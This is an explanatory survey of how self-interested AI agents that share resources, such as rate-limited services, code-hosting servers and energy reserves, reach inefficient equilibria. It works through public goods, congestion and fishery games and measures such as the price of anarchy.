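# When AI agents that share a resource settle on inefficient outcomes

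## Shared resources, self-interested agents and the terms needed

AI agents often depend on shared resources, such as computing time, a network connection, an online service with a cap on requests, or a store of energy. A resource is a common pool if several agents can use it or contribute to it and each agent's choice changes what the others get. When every agent pursues only its own payoff, the group can end up worse off than if all had held back or all had contributed. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. It matters for AI because programs now make many such choices with little supervision.

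*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Many AI assistants, built on large language models (LLMs) and each working for a different user, call the same online service. The service is rate-limited: if too many assistants use it heavily, it throttles requests and everyone waits longer. An assistant that sends as many requests as it can finishes its own user's job sooner, and that user bears only a small part of the delay it causes. If the assistant holds back, its user's job takes longer and most of the benefit goes to other users. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to agree on a fair share. Users can set a general policy for their assistants, but they can't easily step in, because the decisions are too fast and frequent for a person to approve each one.

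### Crawlers on code-hosting sites

Willis and colleagues also cite a real-world case in which crawlers (programs that download web pages in bulk) overloaded small code-hosting sites while collecting training data for language models. Their source is a notice posted on 17 March 2025 by one of those sites, SourceHut (2025). By then, SourceHut had blocked several cloud providers outright, including Google and Microsoft, because of bot traffic from their networks. Some of its other defences made pages unusable for ordinary visitors. A week after the notice, SourceHut installed Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before it can see a page, and closed the incident.

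In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) reported from personal experience at SourceHut that the crawlers caused dozens of brief outages a week and took up 20 to 100 per cent of working time in a given week. They ignored robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors should leave alone, and requested pages that take a lot of computation to produce, such as the line-by-line history of a file. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, each of which made no more than one request in any period DeVault tried to measure, so blocking individual addresses achieved little.

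The trouble has continued. In June, SourceHut (2026) reported that a botnet had got past its usual defences and that the site had switched off many pages to keep the load manageable. In August, Ryabitsev-Prime, who maintains the servers for the Linux kernel's source code, counted about 40,000 requests a minute and estimated that scrapers used roughly a third of processing capacity. In a later post, quoted in *Creepy crawlies* (Willison, 2026), the same administrator wrote that rendering pages for scrapers took more computing than all legitimate access combined.

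Operators infer the purpose of this traffic from its pattern, and one contributor to the kernel thread called AI training "a best guess". The case also differs from the rate-limited service, where the assistants slow one another down, because most of the burden of crawling falls on site operators and human readers. It is unclear whether the crawlers' owners would gain from mutual restraint, but the larger group that also includes everyone who uses or runs the site plainly loses from the crawling.

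AI-written software puts a second kind of load on the same hosts. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (July 2026), from the non-profit code host Codeberg, describes projects with one developer and virtually no users that consume at least as much as some of its largest community projects. SourceHut (2026) made a similar complaint in August about elaborate automated testing that wastes shared build time. Both hosts changed their terms to restrict such projects. Neither published usage figures with its complaint, and SourceHut said its reasons were more political and ethical than material, so this is weaker evidence than the outages. But it matches the assistants' problem more closely, because the developers of these projects use resources they share with other developers.

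### Paying in and taking out

The assistants on the rate-limited service are in an appropriation game, in which each agent decides how much to take from a limited pool. Economists call this a common-pool resource game. In a contribution game, which economists call a public goods game, each agent decides how much to put into a pool whose benefits all the agents share.

Willis and colleagues use a contribution game in which each of *n* agents has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool. The pool multiplies the contributions by a factor *k* and splits the result equally among all the agents, including those that kept their unit. If *c* agents contribute, each agent receives *kc/n*, and those that kept their unit still have it. With six agents and a factor of 2, each contributed unit returns a third of a unit to each agent. The contributor loses two thirds of a unit, the other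 five gain five thirds in total, and the group gains one unit. Each agent ends with 2 units if all six contribute, but only 1 if none does. Yet an agent does better by keeping its unit, whatever the others do. This conflict between individual and group interests exists whenever *k* is between 1 and *n*.

*Social Impact*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example of taking from a shared resource. Each of 100 people can drive, which is worth 10 to the driver and does 100 units of damage to the environment, or walk, which is worth 1 and does none. The damage spreads evenly, so each driver harms every person, including themselves, by 1 unit. Each person therefore has reason to drive, because driving adds 9 to their own result and walking adds only 1. If everyone drives, each person receives 10 and suffers 100, for a result of −90, whereas each would have 1 if everyone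 walked.

The inefficiency in both examples comes from an externality, a harm or benefit to others that an agent's choice causes but its own payoff leaves out. The driver's payoff leaves out 99 units of harm. The contributor's payoff leaves out five thirds of a unit of benefit, which the others don't receive if the agent keeps its unit. Refusing to contribute and taking too much are therefore the same incentive problem, except that the agent's payoff leaves out a benefit to others in the first case and a harm in the second.

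An agent can benefit from a public good without reducing what the others get from it, but a unit that one agent removes from a limited stock is gone for the others, and the stock can collapse. In the appropriation game that Willis and colleagues use, if every agent harvests intensively from a full stock in one round, nothing is left for later rounds.

The theory grew out of the study of fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that overfishing occurs because the sea yields no economic rent, or surplus over costs, when fishers compete individually for fish they own in common, and extended the argument to petroleum, hunting and trapping. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made the idea famous with the example of a herdsman who gains from each added animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, and concluded that "Freedom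 in a commons brings ruin to all." Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that the theory is usually credited first to Gordon and another economist, Scott, neither of whom Hardin mentions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed Hardin's conclusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, cite her 1990 work for the finding that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring and graduated sanctions. In *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised Nobel lecture from 2009, Ostrom reported that isolated, anonymous people overharvest in laboratory experiments, and that letting them talk reduces it. The assistants on the rate-limited service can also fairly be described as isolated and anonymous. Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, applied the argument to artificial agents long before language models,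 and discussed conventions, private ownership of the resource and mutually agreed coercion as possible remedies.

### Equilibrium, welfare and the size of the loss

Two assistants, A and B, are enough to define the remaining terms. Each uses the service either with restraint or aggressively. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B restrained | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
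| **A restrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A aggressive** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual aggression is one, since an assistant that switched to restraint would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not, because either assistant could go from 3 to 4 by switching to aggression. The outcomes in which only one assistant shows restraint are not equilibria either, because that assistant could go from 1 to 2 by switching to aggression.

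Welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs, and the social optimum is the set of choices that maximizes it. Here the optimum is mutual restraint, with welfare of 6, compared with 4 at the equilibrium. The price of anarchy is welfare at the optimum divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium, which here is 6/4, or 1.5. A value of 1 would mean no loss. When a study measures costs such as delay instead of payoffs, the ratio is inverted so that a larger number still means a larger loss. The price of stability is the same ratio calculated with the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The table has only one equilibrium, so the two prices are equal.

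The ratio is meaningful only when welfare is positive. In the driving example, the optimum is worth 100 and the equilibrium −9,000, so the ratio is −0.01, which doesn't show how inefficient the equilibrium is. Adding the same amount to every payoff also changes the ratio, even though everyone's incentives stay the same.

The assistants can reach the bad result without seeing the table. An independent learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour from its own rewards alone and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Many are reinforcement learners, which try an action, receive a number called a reward, and use it to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. They occasionally try other actions in case those turn out better. When two such learners share the service, aggressive use earns each of them one unit more than restraint, whatever the other is doing. Simple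 learners will therefore tend to drift towards aggression and end up with 2 each. Each experiences the harm done by the other only as lower rewards from its environment.

An assistant built on a language model may not learn in this sense. It can act on its instructions and what it has read so far, or follow a strategy fixed in advance, as the models that Willis and colleagues tested did. It faces the same situation in the table, but may reach a given cell in quite a different way.

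### Three ways to reach a bad outcome

People tend to call any depleted pool a tragedy of the commons, which runs together failures that need different remedies.

In the table, mutual aggression is the only equilibrium. The one-round contribution game also has only one equilibrium, in which every agent keeps its unit, because keeping it is always the better choice. In theory, a promise of restraint does not help, because each agent would still gain by breaking it, though Ostrom's finding about talk shows that people do not always behave as the theory predicts. The reliable remedy is to change the payoffs or the game, for instance by having the same agents meet again. In games with this problem, the price of stability is above 1, which means that even the best equilibrium is worse than the best possible outcome.

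If the service throttles heavy users so quickly that aggression against a restrained partner earns 2.5 instead of 4, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, since no agent would give up 3 for 2.5. Mutual aggression remains an equilibrium too, so the price of stability falls to 1 while the price of anarchy stays at 1.5. Willis and colleagues include a game of this type, in which a group averts a disaster only if enough members contribute. Suppose there are four agents and two contributions are needed, where contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and safety raises every agent's payoff by 2. In one equilibrium nobody contributes and welfare is 4, because a lone contributor would lose 1 without averting the disaster. In another, exactly two agents contribute and welfare is 10, the highest possible. An agent that expects the others to hold back does best to hold back too, so the obstacle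 is the agents' expectations, and a credible signal or a convention could be enough to remove it without changing the payoffs.

Agents that learn can also fail to settle on any outcome. Imagine 100 assistants choosing between two identical servers, where an even split is an equilibrium and also the best outcome. Suppose they all see that the first server had 60 users in the last round and the second had 40. If they all switch to the less crowded server, the second gets 100 users, and in the next round they all move to the first. Neither price measures this loss, because the agents never reach the equilibrium. The loss comes from acting on outdated information. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) makes a related point about distributed programs, which is that uncertain and delayed information can produce public-goods problems even when a designer builds the whole system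 for a single goal.

These failures can look alike from outside. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four copies of the same language model a shared energy reserve that regrows, and told each copy to maintain its own electricity service. When demand exceeded the fastest rate at which the reserve could regrow, the agents overdrew it. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued a payoff one round later at 95 per cent of the same payoff now. The incentives therefore did not require depletion for agents that patient, though someone who saw only the depleted reserve might blame them. The agents' behaviour looked more like that of users who care less about later rounds.

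## How much is lost when each agent decides once

The loss is easiest to calculate when all agents choose once, at the same time. The simplest models assume this, and they also assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, though agents that learn don't always reach one.

### Contributions with a constant return

The contribution game described earlier changes little if agents can also pay in part of their unit. If agent *i* pays in *cᵢ* and all *n* agents together pay in *C*, the agent's payoff is

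1 − *cᵢ* + (*k*/*n*)*C*

where *k* is again the factor by which the pool multiplies contributions. When *k* is between 1 and *n*, an agent gets back only *k*/*n* of each unit it pays in, so nobody pays in anything and welfare is *n*. The optimum is full contribution, with welfare of *nk*. The price of anarchy is *nk*/*n*, or simply *k*.

The number of agents doesn't appear in the result, but it limits how large *k* can be before the problem goes away. With 100 agents, *k* could be 99 and nobody would contribute, so the group would lose a factor of 99. If *k* rose above 100, each agent would gain by contributing and the loss would vanish. The loss is thus greatest just below that threshold, where contributing would leave an agent only slightly worse off and would benefit the group greatly.

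### Contributions with a diminishing return

In most pools the first units are worth more than the later ones. A simple way to model this is to let the benefit grow with the square root of the pool, so that agent *i* receives

*b*√*C* − *cᵢ*

where *b* is a positive number that sets how valuable the pool is, and an agent can pay in as much as it likes. An agent has reason to pay in more as long as its own extra benefit, *b*/(2√*C*), exceeds the cost of 1. Contributions therefore stop at *C* = *b*²/4. The group should count the benefit to all *n* agents, *nb*/(2√*C*), and stop only at *C* = *n*²*b*²/4. The equilibrium pool is 1/*n*² of the optimal one.

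Welfare is *nb*√*C* − *C*. Substituting the two pool sizes gives *b*²(2*n* − 1)/4 at the equilibrium and *n*²*b*²/4 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is *n*²/(2*n* − 1). With ten agents and *b* = 2, the agents contribute 1 unit in total instead of the optimal 100, and welfare is 19 instead of 100, lower by a factor of about 5.3. Welfare falls proportionally less than the pool does because the first units contributed are the most valuable.

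The equilibrium pool is *b*²/4 regardless of the number of agents. If a newcomer contributes, the others have reason to cut back by the same amount between them. The model determines only the total, not how it is divided among the agents. In the example with ten agents, one could contribute the whole unit and the other nine nothing, and none would gain by changing its contribution.

Agents may also have other uses for what they could contribute. In *The Networked Common Goods Game*, Tan (2010) gives each agent one unit of effort to divide among the goods it has access to, some of which it shares with others. At equilibrium, the total effort each good receives depends only on who has access to which goods, as long as the benefit functions are smooth and have diminishing returns. The loss, however, depends heavily on the exact benefit functions, and Tan shows that it can grow almost in proportion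 to the size of the network.

Suppose 100 agents each divide one unit of effort between a private good and a good that all of them share. Each agent balances the two by putting about 1 per cent of its effort into the shared good, so each good receives about 0.99 units in total. If the benefit of a good is the effort in it raised to the power 0.9, each agent receives about 2. Each would receive about 63 if they all put everything into the shared good, so the loss is a factor of about 32. With a power of 0.1, the agents behave the same way, but the loss is only a factor of about 1.2 because extra effort on the shared good adds so little. An observer therefore can't tell how much the agents lose from their choices alone.

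### Taking from a limited pool

Now let agents draw on a resource that gets worse with use, such as a network connection that slows down. Agent *i* uses an amount *xᵢ*, total use is *X*, and the agent's payoff is

*xᵢ*(1 − *X*)

A unit of use is worth 1 when the pool is idle and nothing when total use *X* reaches 1. If an agent uses slightly more, it gains 1 − *X* on each extra unit but lowers the value of the *xᵢ* units it already uses. It stops adding units when the two effects are equal, at *xᵢ* = 1 − *X*. Since this holds for all *n* agents, each uses 1/(*n* + 1) and total use is *n*/(*n* + 1).

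Welfare is *X*(1 − *X*), where *X* is the share of the pool in use, and it peaks at 1/4 when *X* = 1/2. With *n* agents, equilibrium welfare is *n*/(*n* + 1)², so the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best welfare to equilibrium welfare, is (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*). A single agent loses nothing, because all the harm falls on its own use. The ratio is 1.125 for two agents and about 3 for ten, because ten agents together use 91 per cent of the pool when half would be best. As more agents join, total use approaches 1 and welfare approaches 0, much as Gordon argued for fisheries.

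This result assumes that active agents get a negative payoff when use exceeds capacity, so they cut back. If an overloaded service instead returns nothing and everyone gets 0, there is a second equilibrium, with welfare 0, in which every agent asks for the full capacity. No agent can restore the service by asking for less on its own, so none has a reason to. The price of anarchy then has no upper limit, while the price of stability is still (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*). A service that slows down gradually and keeps penalizing heavy users avoids this zero-welfare equilibrium, although its users still take too much.

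### Two roads and linear delays

In other settings, the loss has an upper limit that holds for any number of agents. The economist Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, present it as a choice between two roads. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the traffic uses it. There are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on the others.

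The second road never takes more than an hour, so every driver chooses it, and every trip takes an hour. If half the drivers took the first road, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are therefore both 60/45, or 4/3. The roads could also be two servers, a slow one with capacity to spare and a fast one that slows under load.

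In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) recommends calculating the price of anarchy before blaming a training algorithm for poor group results. In Pigou's example, agents that have each learned to minimize their own delay would still take a third longer than necessary, and a better algorithm would not help. A gap larger than the price of anarchy points to a failure of learning.

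The factor of 4/3 is also the largest possible for any network with linear delays, meaning that a link with load *x* takes *ax* + *b* for some non-negative *a* and *b*. This holds for any network size and any number of destinations. To prove it, let *f* be the load on a link at equilibrium and *g* its load at the optimum. At equilibrium every driver is on a fastest route, so if the delays stayed as they are, moving everyone to the routes they take at the optimum would not reduce the total. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most the sum, over all links, of *g*(*af* + *b*). Each of these terms equals the link's optimal cost, *g*(*ag* + *b*), plus *ag*(*f* − *g*). Since *g*(*f* − *g*) is never more than *f*²/4, the added part is at most a quarter of the link's equilibrium cost, *f*(*af* + *b*). The total equilibrium cost is then at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of itself, which makes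 it at most 4/3 of the optimal cost.

When delays rise more steeply, this limit no longer applies. In *Routing Games*, Roughgarden (2007) changes the delay on Pigou's second road from *x* to *x* raised to a power *p*. All drivers still take that road and need an hour, but if a few switched to the other road, the rest would now travel much faster. The price of anarchy is about 2.15 when *p* is 4 and about 3.5 when *p* is 10, and it grows without limit as *p* increases. This case resembles services that stay fast until they are almost full and then slow abruptly.

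### When each agent is large enough to matter

When the number of agents is limited, each one adds noticeably to the load on the resources it uses, and the ceiling for linear delays rises to 5/2. In *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008) construct an example with three agents and six resources, where the delay at each resource equals its number of users. Each agent has its own main resource and its own spare. It can use both of these, or it can use the main resources of the other two agents and the spare of the next agent.

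If all three agents use their own pair, each has a delay of 2. If all three take the longer option, each main resource has two users and each spare has one, so each agent has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent that switched back to its own pair would share its main resource with two others and its spare with one. Its delay would still be 3 + 2 = 5, so it has no reason to switch.

The upper limit of 5/2 follows from the same kind of argument as before. Let *f* and *g* now be the numbers of users of a resource at equilibrium and at the optimum. An agent that moves to a resource increases the load there by one, so the comparison involves *g*(*f* + 1) instead of *gf*. For whole numbers, *g*(*f* + 1) is at most *f*²/3 + 5*g*²/3. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most a third of itself plus five thirds of the optimal cost, so it is at most 5/2 times the optimal cost. Sakos (2025) also shows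 in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* that neither 4/3 nor 5/2 can be lowered for linear delays.

The three agents in the example can avoid any loss. Using their own pairs is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, and they would only need to agree to start there. In some other games with linear delays, even the best equilibrium is worse than the optimum, but its total delay is never more than about 1.58 times the optimal total. Much of the possible loss therefore comes from settling on the wrong equilibrium.

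Real agents may also settle for less than the best choice. Christodoulou and colleagues consider agents that switch only if doing so would cut their cost by more than a given margin. If agents tolerate a cost up to 10 per cent above that of their best alternative, the ceiling rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 for a limited number of agents and from 1.33 to about 1.52 for very many small ones. This tolerance can also help, because it makes more good outcomes stable. If agents tolerate twice the cost of their best alternative, the optimum is stable.

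### When a new option makes everyone worse off

An extra option can leave agents worse off, even though they are free to ignore it. This is known as Braess's paradox. In Roughgarden's version, two routes lead from start to finish. One begins with a link that takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the traffic uses it, and ends with a link that always takes an hour. The other has the same kinds of link in reverse order. The traffic splits evenly, so every trip takes an hour and a half.

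Engineers then connect the midpoints of the two routes with a link that takes no time. Drivers can now take both links that slow down with traffic and avoid the two with fixed travel times. Since the links that slow down never take more than an hour each, the new route is never slower than either old one, so everyone takes it. Those two links then carry all the traffic, and every trip takes two hours. A driver who went back to an old route would also need two hours.

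The equilibrium was optimal before the link was added, and now the price of anarchy is 4/3. With linear delays and many small agents, an added link can't increase total delay by more than this factor. The old traffic pattern is still possible in the new network, so the new optimum is no worse than the old equilibrium, and total delay at the new equilibrium is at most 4/3 of that optimum. For software agents, the new link could be a tool that lets all of them skip a slow but uncrowded step.

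### Sharing a link by bidding

Agents can also compete for a fixed amount of a resource by bidding. In proportional sharing, each user of a network link pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of all bids. Welfare here means the total value that users get from the capacity. Payments are left out because they only move money from the users to the link's owner.

In an example from Roughgarden and Tardos, one user values the whole link at 2, each of the other *n* − 1 users values it at 1, and a partial share is worth a proportional amount. The best outcome gives the first user the whole link, for a value of 2. This can't be an equilibrium, because if nobody else bids, the first user can cut its bid and still get everything. When others do bid, the first user limits its bid, because a higher one raises the price of all the capacity it buys.

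If *B* is the sum of all bids, a user with share *s* gains an extra share of (1 − *s*)/*B* for each extra unit it bids. At equilibrium the value of that extra share equals 1, so *B* is 2(1 − *s*) for the first user and 1 − *s* for each of the others. Solving these equations for *n* users gives the first user a share of *n*/(2*n* − 1). With two users, it gets two thirds of the link and the total value is 5/3. As *n* grows, its share approaches half and the total value approaches 3/2, which is three quarters of the optimum. No set of users sharing a link of fixed capacity gets less than three quarters of the optimum, as long as additional capacity never becomes more valuable to a user as its share grows, so the price of anarchy is again at most 4/3.

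Capacity may also be elastic, meaning that the operator can supply more at a rising cost. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018) subtract this cost from the users' total value and find that at most about 34 per cent of the optimum is lost, a price of anarchy of about 1.52. In both cases the loss arises only because users allow for their own effect on the price. If every user takes the price as given, which is a fair approximation when none is large, the equilibrium is optimal. More competitors can therefore remove the loss if each stays small and pays for what it uses, whereas they increase the loss in the appropriation game, where use is free.

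### Agents that differ

The ceiling of 4/3 for linear delays holds even when agents have different starting points and destinations, but it assumes that an hour of delay matters equally to all of them. When access to the resource is worth much more to some agents than to others, the loss may have no ceiling.

*Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2020) studies a large, fixed population of small agents that keep returning for more work, such as drivers for a ride-hailing service. If too many want the same kind of job, they queue for it. Suppose there are 2 units of agents, and every job takes one hour. Good jobs pay 2, but each hour only enough arrive for 1 unit of agents. Other jobs pay 1 and are unlimited. Everyone queues for the good jobs, because waiting an hour and then working an hour for 2 is as good as working two hours at 1 each. Together the agents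 earn 2 per hour. If half of them did the other jobs, nobody would wait and the total would be 3.

If all agents are of one type, the optimum is worth at most twice the equilibrium. Suppose the agents followed the optimal plan but still waited as long for each scarce resource as they do at equilibrium. Waiting at equilibrium takes up at most all of their time, so the plan would need at most twice the time they have. Counting waiting time, the agents can't earn more per hour from any activity than they do at equilibrium, so the plan can earn at most twice as much.

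This argument fails if some agents earn more per hour than others, because the hours of waiting may then fall on those whose time is worth most. Courcoubetis and Dimakis give an example from crowdsourcing. One task arrives per hour, and each takes an hour to do. There is 1 unit of skilled agents, for whom a task is worth 100, and 100 units of unskilled agents, for whom it is worth 1. The best plan gives every task to the skilled agents and yields 100 per hour. But in a queue all agents get an equal share of the tasks, so the skilled agents get only one in 101. The total is then slightly less than 2 per hour, and the price of anarchy is 50.5. This ratio grows without limit as the difference in value and the number of unskilled agents increase together.

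Differences in how much traffic each agent puts on the network matter less. When delays are linear, they raise the ceiling only from 2.5 to about 2.62, according to Roughgarden.

### Why some losses grow with the number of agents

The table gives the price of anarchy for different numbers of agents, *n*. The column for linear delays shows the worst case when all agents have the same options, which Christodoulou and colleagues give as (5*n* − 2)/(2*n* + 1).

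| Agents | Contributions, diminishing return | Appropriation game | Linear delays, worst case | Link-sharing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.80 | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 3.03 | 2.29 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 25.5 | 2.48 | 1.33 |

In the contribution game, an agent counts only its own 1/*n* share of the benefit, so it ignores more of the benefit as the number of agents grows. With linear delays, an additional small user of a link with load *x* bears a delay of *ax* + *b* and adds a total of *ax* to the delays of others. It therefore counts at least half of the total delay it causes, no matter how many others there are. With steeper delays it counts a smaller share, so the loss can be larger.

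The appropriation game is harder to explain in this way, because its delays are linear too. Each unit of use has a value of 1 and loses *X* to congestion. The game is Pigou's example in another form. Suppose ten agents each control a tenth of Pigou's traffic and can divide it between the roads. An agent that sends *xᵢ* down the congestible road has a total delay of *xᵢX* on that road and 1/10 − *xᵢ* on the other. The sum is 1/10 − *xᵢ*(1 − *X*), a constant minus the agent's payoff in the appropriation game, so the ten agents make the same choices in both games.

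Yet the price of anarchy differs between the two. In Pigou's example, total delay is about 0.917 at the equilibrium and 0.75 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.22. In the appropriation game the ratio is 3.03. As the number of agents grows, the first ratio approaches 4/3 and the second grows without limit. They differ only because the first is based on time spent travelling and the second on time saved compared with the slow road. So the limit in Pigou's example is low partly because even the best plan can't avoid a large delay.

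### The choice of zero and of units

In *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) object to the usual ratio mainly because of this dependence. They consider an access road that everyone must take before choosing a route, which adds the same amount of time to every trip. A one-hour access road lowers the ratio in Pigou's example from 1.33 to 1.14, and a nine-hour one lowers it to 1.03. A planner could therefore make a network look almost perfectly efficient just by including more shared road in it. With payoffs, a change in what is counted can instead raise the ratio. If we count only what agents gain beyond their initial unit in the contribution game with constant returns, welfare at the equilibrium is 0 and the ratio is infinite instead of *k*.

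The invariant price of anarchy is based on what each agent saves compared with its reservation cost, the cost at which it would give up and leave. Adding an access road raises the cost of travelling and the reservation cost by the same amount, so the savings stay the same. The measure is the welfare from these savings at the optimum divided by the welfare from them at the worst equilibrium.

This replaces an arbitrary zero with a meaningful one, but someone still has to know where that zero lies. If Pigou's drivers would stay at home rather than travel for more than two hours, they save 1 hour each at the equilibrium and an average of 1.25 hours at the optimum, so the ratio is 1.25. If they would stay at home rather than travel for more than 1.1 hours, the ratio is 3.5. Shilov and colleagues apply their measure to a model of Zurich's road network and assume a large reservation cost because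 travellers have no convenient alternative. A large reservation cost brings the ratio of summed savings closer to 1. The difference in welfare between the optimum and the equilibrium doesn't depend on the zero, so it is worth reporting next to any ratio.

Units cause a separate problem when agents' payoffs aren't all in money or time. In the earlier table with two assistants, mutual restraint gave 3 each and mutual aggression 2 each, for a price of anarchy of 1.5. Tripling all of A's payoffs gives neither assistant a reason to act differently, and the equilibrium is now worth 6 + 2 = 8. But the supposed optimum is now for A to be aggressive and B restrained, which gives a sum of 13 and raises the ratio to 13/8. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, report the same shift from 3/2 to 13/8 in their own example. They recommend multiplying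 the agents' payoffs instead of adding them, after setting each agent's zero at the outcome where it gets nothing. The ratio of the products is 9/4 both before and after A's payoffs are tripled.

The choice of how to combine the agents' payoffs can reverse a practical decision. In a small example from the 2025 paper, two travellers with different priorities share a network. A toll on the congested link raises the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 if the measure adds their savings, but lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057 if the measure multiplies them. The toll makes no difference if the measure counts only the worse-off traveller. Adding is reasonable when the agents' payoffs share a unit, such as seconds of waiting, but harder to defend when a designer has set each agent's reward on its own scale.

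Even when all costs are in the same unit, their sum can understate the loss to the group. Roughgarden and Tardos describe *m* jobs that each choose among *m* identical machines, where a job's cost is the number of jobs on its machine. One job per machine is an optimal equilibrium, but jobs that can't coordinate may choose at random, which is also an equilibrium. Each job then expects slightly fewer than 2 jobs on its machine, including itself, so the summed cost is less than twice the optimum for any *m*. But the number of jobs on the most crowded machine keeps growing as *m* increases, and this is the number that matters if the group has to wait for its last job to finish.

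## How regrowth and patience change the loss

When a resource regrows, what agents leave today determines how much they can take tomorrow. The loss then depends on how fast the stock recovers and on how much agents care about later rounds. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much agents value a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. Patient agents have a factor close to 1.

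### Regrowth and open access

In the standard model, which is called logistic, a stock *S* grows each year by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

where *K* is the largest stock the environment can hold and *r* is the growth rate when the stock is small. Growth is low near zero, where there is little to reproduce, and low again near *K*, where there is little room. It peaks at *rK*/4 when the stock is half of *K*. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that users can take every year without shrinking the stock.

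*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) combines this rule with the costs and revenues of fishing to derive Gordon's result for fisheries. Suppose the sea can hold 100 tonnes of fish and *r* is 0.4, so the maximum sustainable yield is 10 tonnes a year at a stock of 50. Each year a boat catches 1 per cent of the stock and costs 0.2 to run, and a tonne of fish sells for 1. A boat makes a profit whenever the stock is above 20 tonnes, so under open access, where anyone may join, boats keep arriving until the stock falls to 20. By then 32 boats share a catch of 6.4 tonnes, which just covers their costs and leaves no surplus. With 16 boats the stock would stay at 60, the catch would be 9.6 tonnes and the surplus would be 6.4. The surplus is largest at a stock above 50 because fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them.

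A fixed group does better than a crowd that anyone can join. If *n* owners each choose a number of boats once and care only about the long run, the yearly surplus is proportional to *X*(1 − *X*), where *X* is the total number of boats divided by 32. This has the same form as the appropriation game, so the price of anarchy is also the same.

The stock at which boats stop arriving depends on what fishing costs. If each boat cost 0.05 to run, boats would keep arriving until only 5 tonnes of fish were left. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, in *Harvesting the Commons*, warn that a fall in harvesting costs can tip an unmanaged commons into ruin. Software agents that pay almost nothing per request are close to the lowest harvesting cost possible.

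An impatient owner can run down a stock even without sharing it. A sole owner leaves a tonne in the sea only if the extra growth and cheaper fishing it brings are worth more than the interest they could earn on the money from selling it now. In the example, an owner who doesn't discount the future keeps 60 tonnes, one who discounts at 5 per cent a year keeps 56, and one who discounts at 40 per cent keeps 37. As the discount rate rises further, the stock approaches 20 tonnes, the same as under open access. Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that depletion always comes from a lack of property rights.

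### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) combines the two causes in a model with an exact solution. In each round, every user sees the stock *x* and takes an amount *c*. If the users leave a total of *y*, the next stock is *y* raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1. An untouched stock settles at 1. A user's payoff in each round is log *c*, so a given percentage change in its harvest always changes its payoff by the same amount. The discount factor is *d*. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) solves the model for one owner and for two users, and the solution extends easily to *n* users.

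Suppose every user always takes a fixed share of the stock. If the stock is 1 per cent larger now, a user's harvest is 1 per cent larger in this round, *a* per cent in the next, *a*² per cent in the one after, and so on. After discounting, the total benefit is 1 + *ad* + (*ad*)² + …, or 1/(1 − *ad*), times the benefit of a single harvest that is 1 per cent larger.

Now let one user take a small extra amount *e*. Its payoff in this round rises by *e*/*c*. The amount left falls by a fraction *e*/*y*, which lowers the next stock by a fraction *ae*/*y* and costs the user *d*/(1 − *ad*) times that fraction. The user stops taking more when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

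*y* = *c* × *ad*/(1 − *ad*)

All *n* users make the same calculation, and what they take and what they leave must add up to the stock, so *nc* + *y* = *x*. Substituting for *c* gives the share of the stock that they leave:

*y*/*x* = *ad*/(*n* − (*n* − 1)*ad*)

A single owner leaves a share *ad* of the stock. In the long run, regrowth returns the stock to the same level each period, and that level equals the share left raised to the power *a*/(1 − *a*). When *a* is 0.5, that power is 1, so the long-run stock equals the share left.

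| Users | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.95 | *d* close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

With *d* = 0.95, for example, two users leave 0.475/1.525, or about 0.31, and five leave 0.475/3.1, or about 0.15. If the five were almost perfectly patient, the stock would rise only to 0.17, a third of what an equally patient sole owner would keep.

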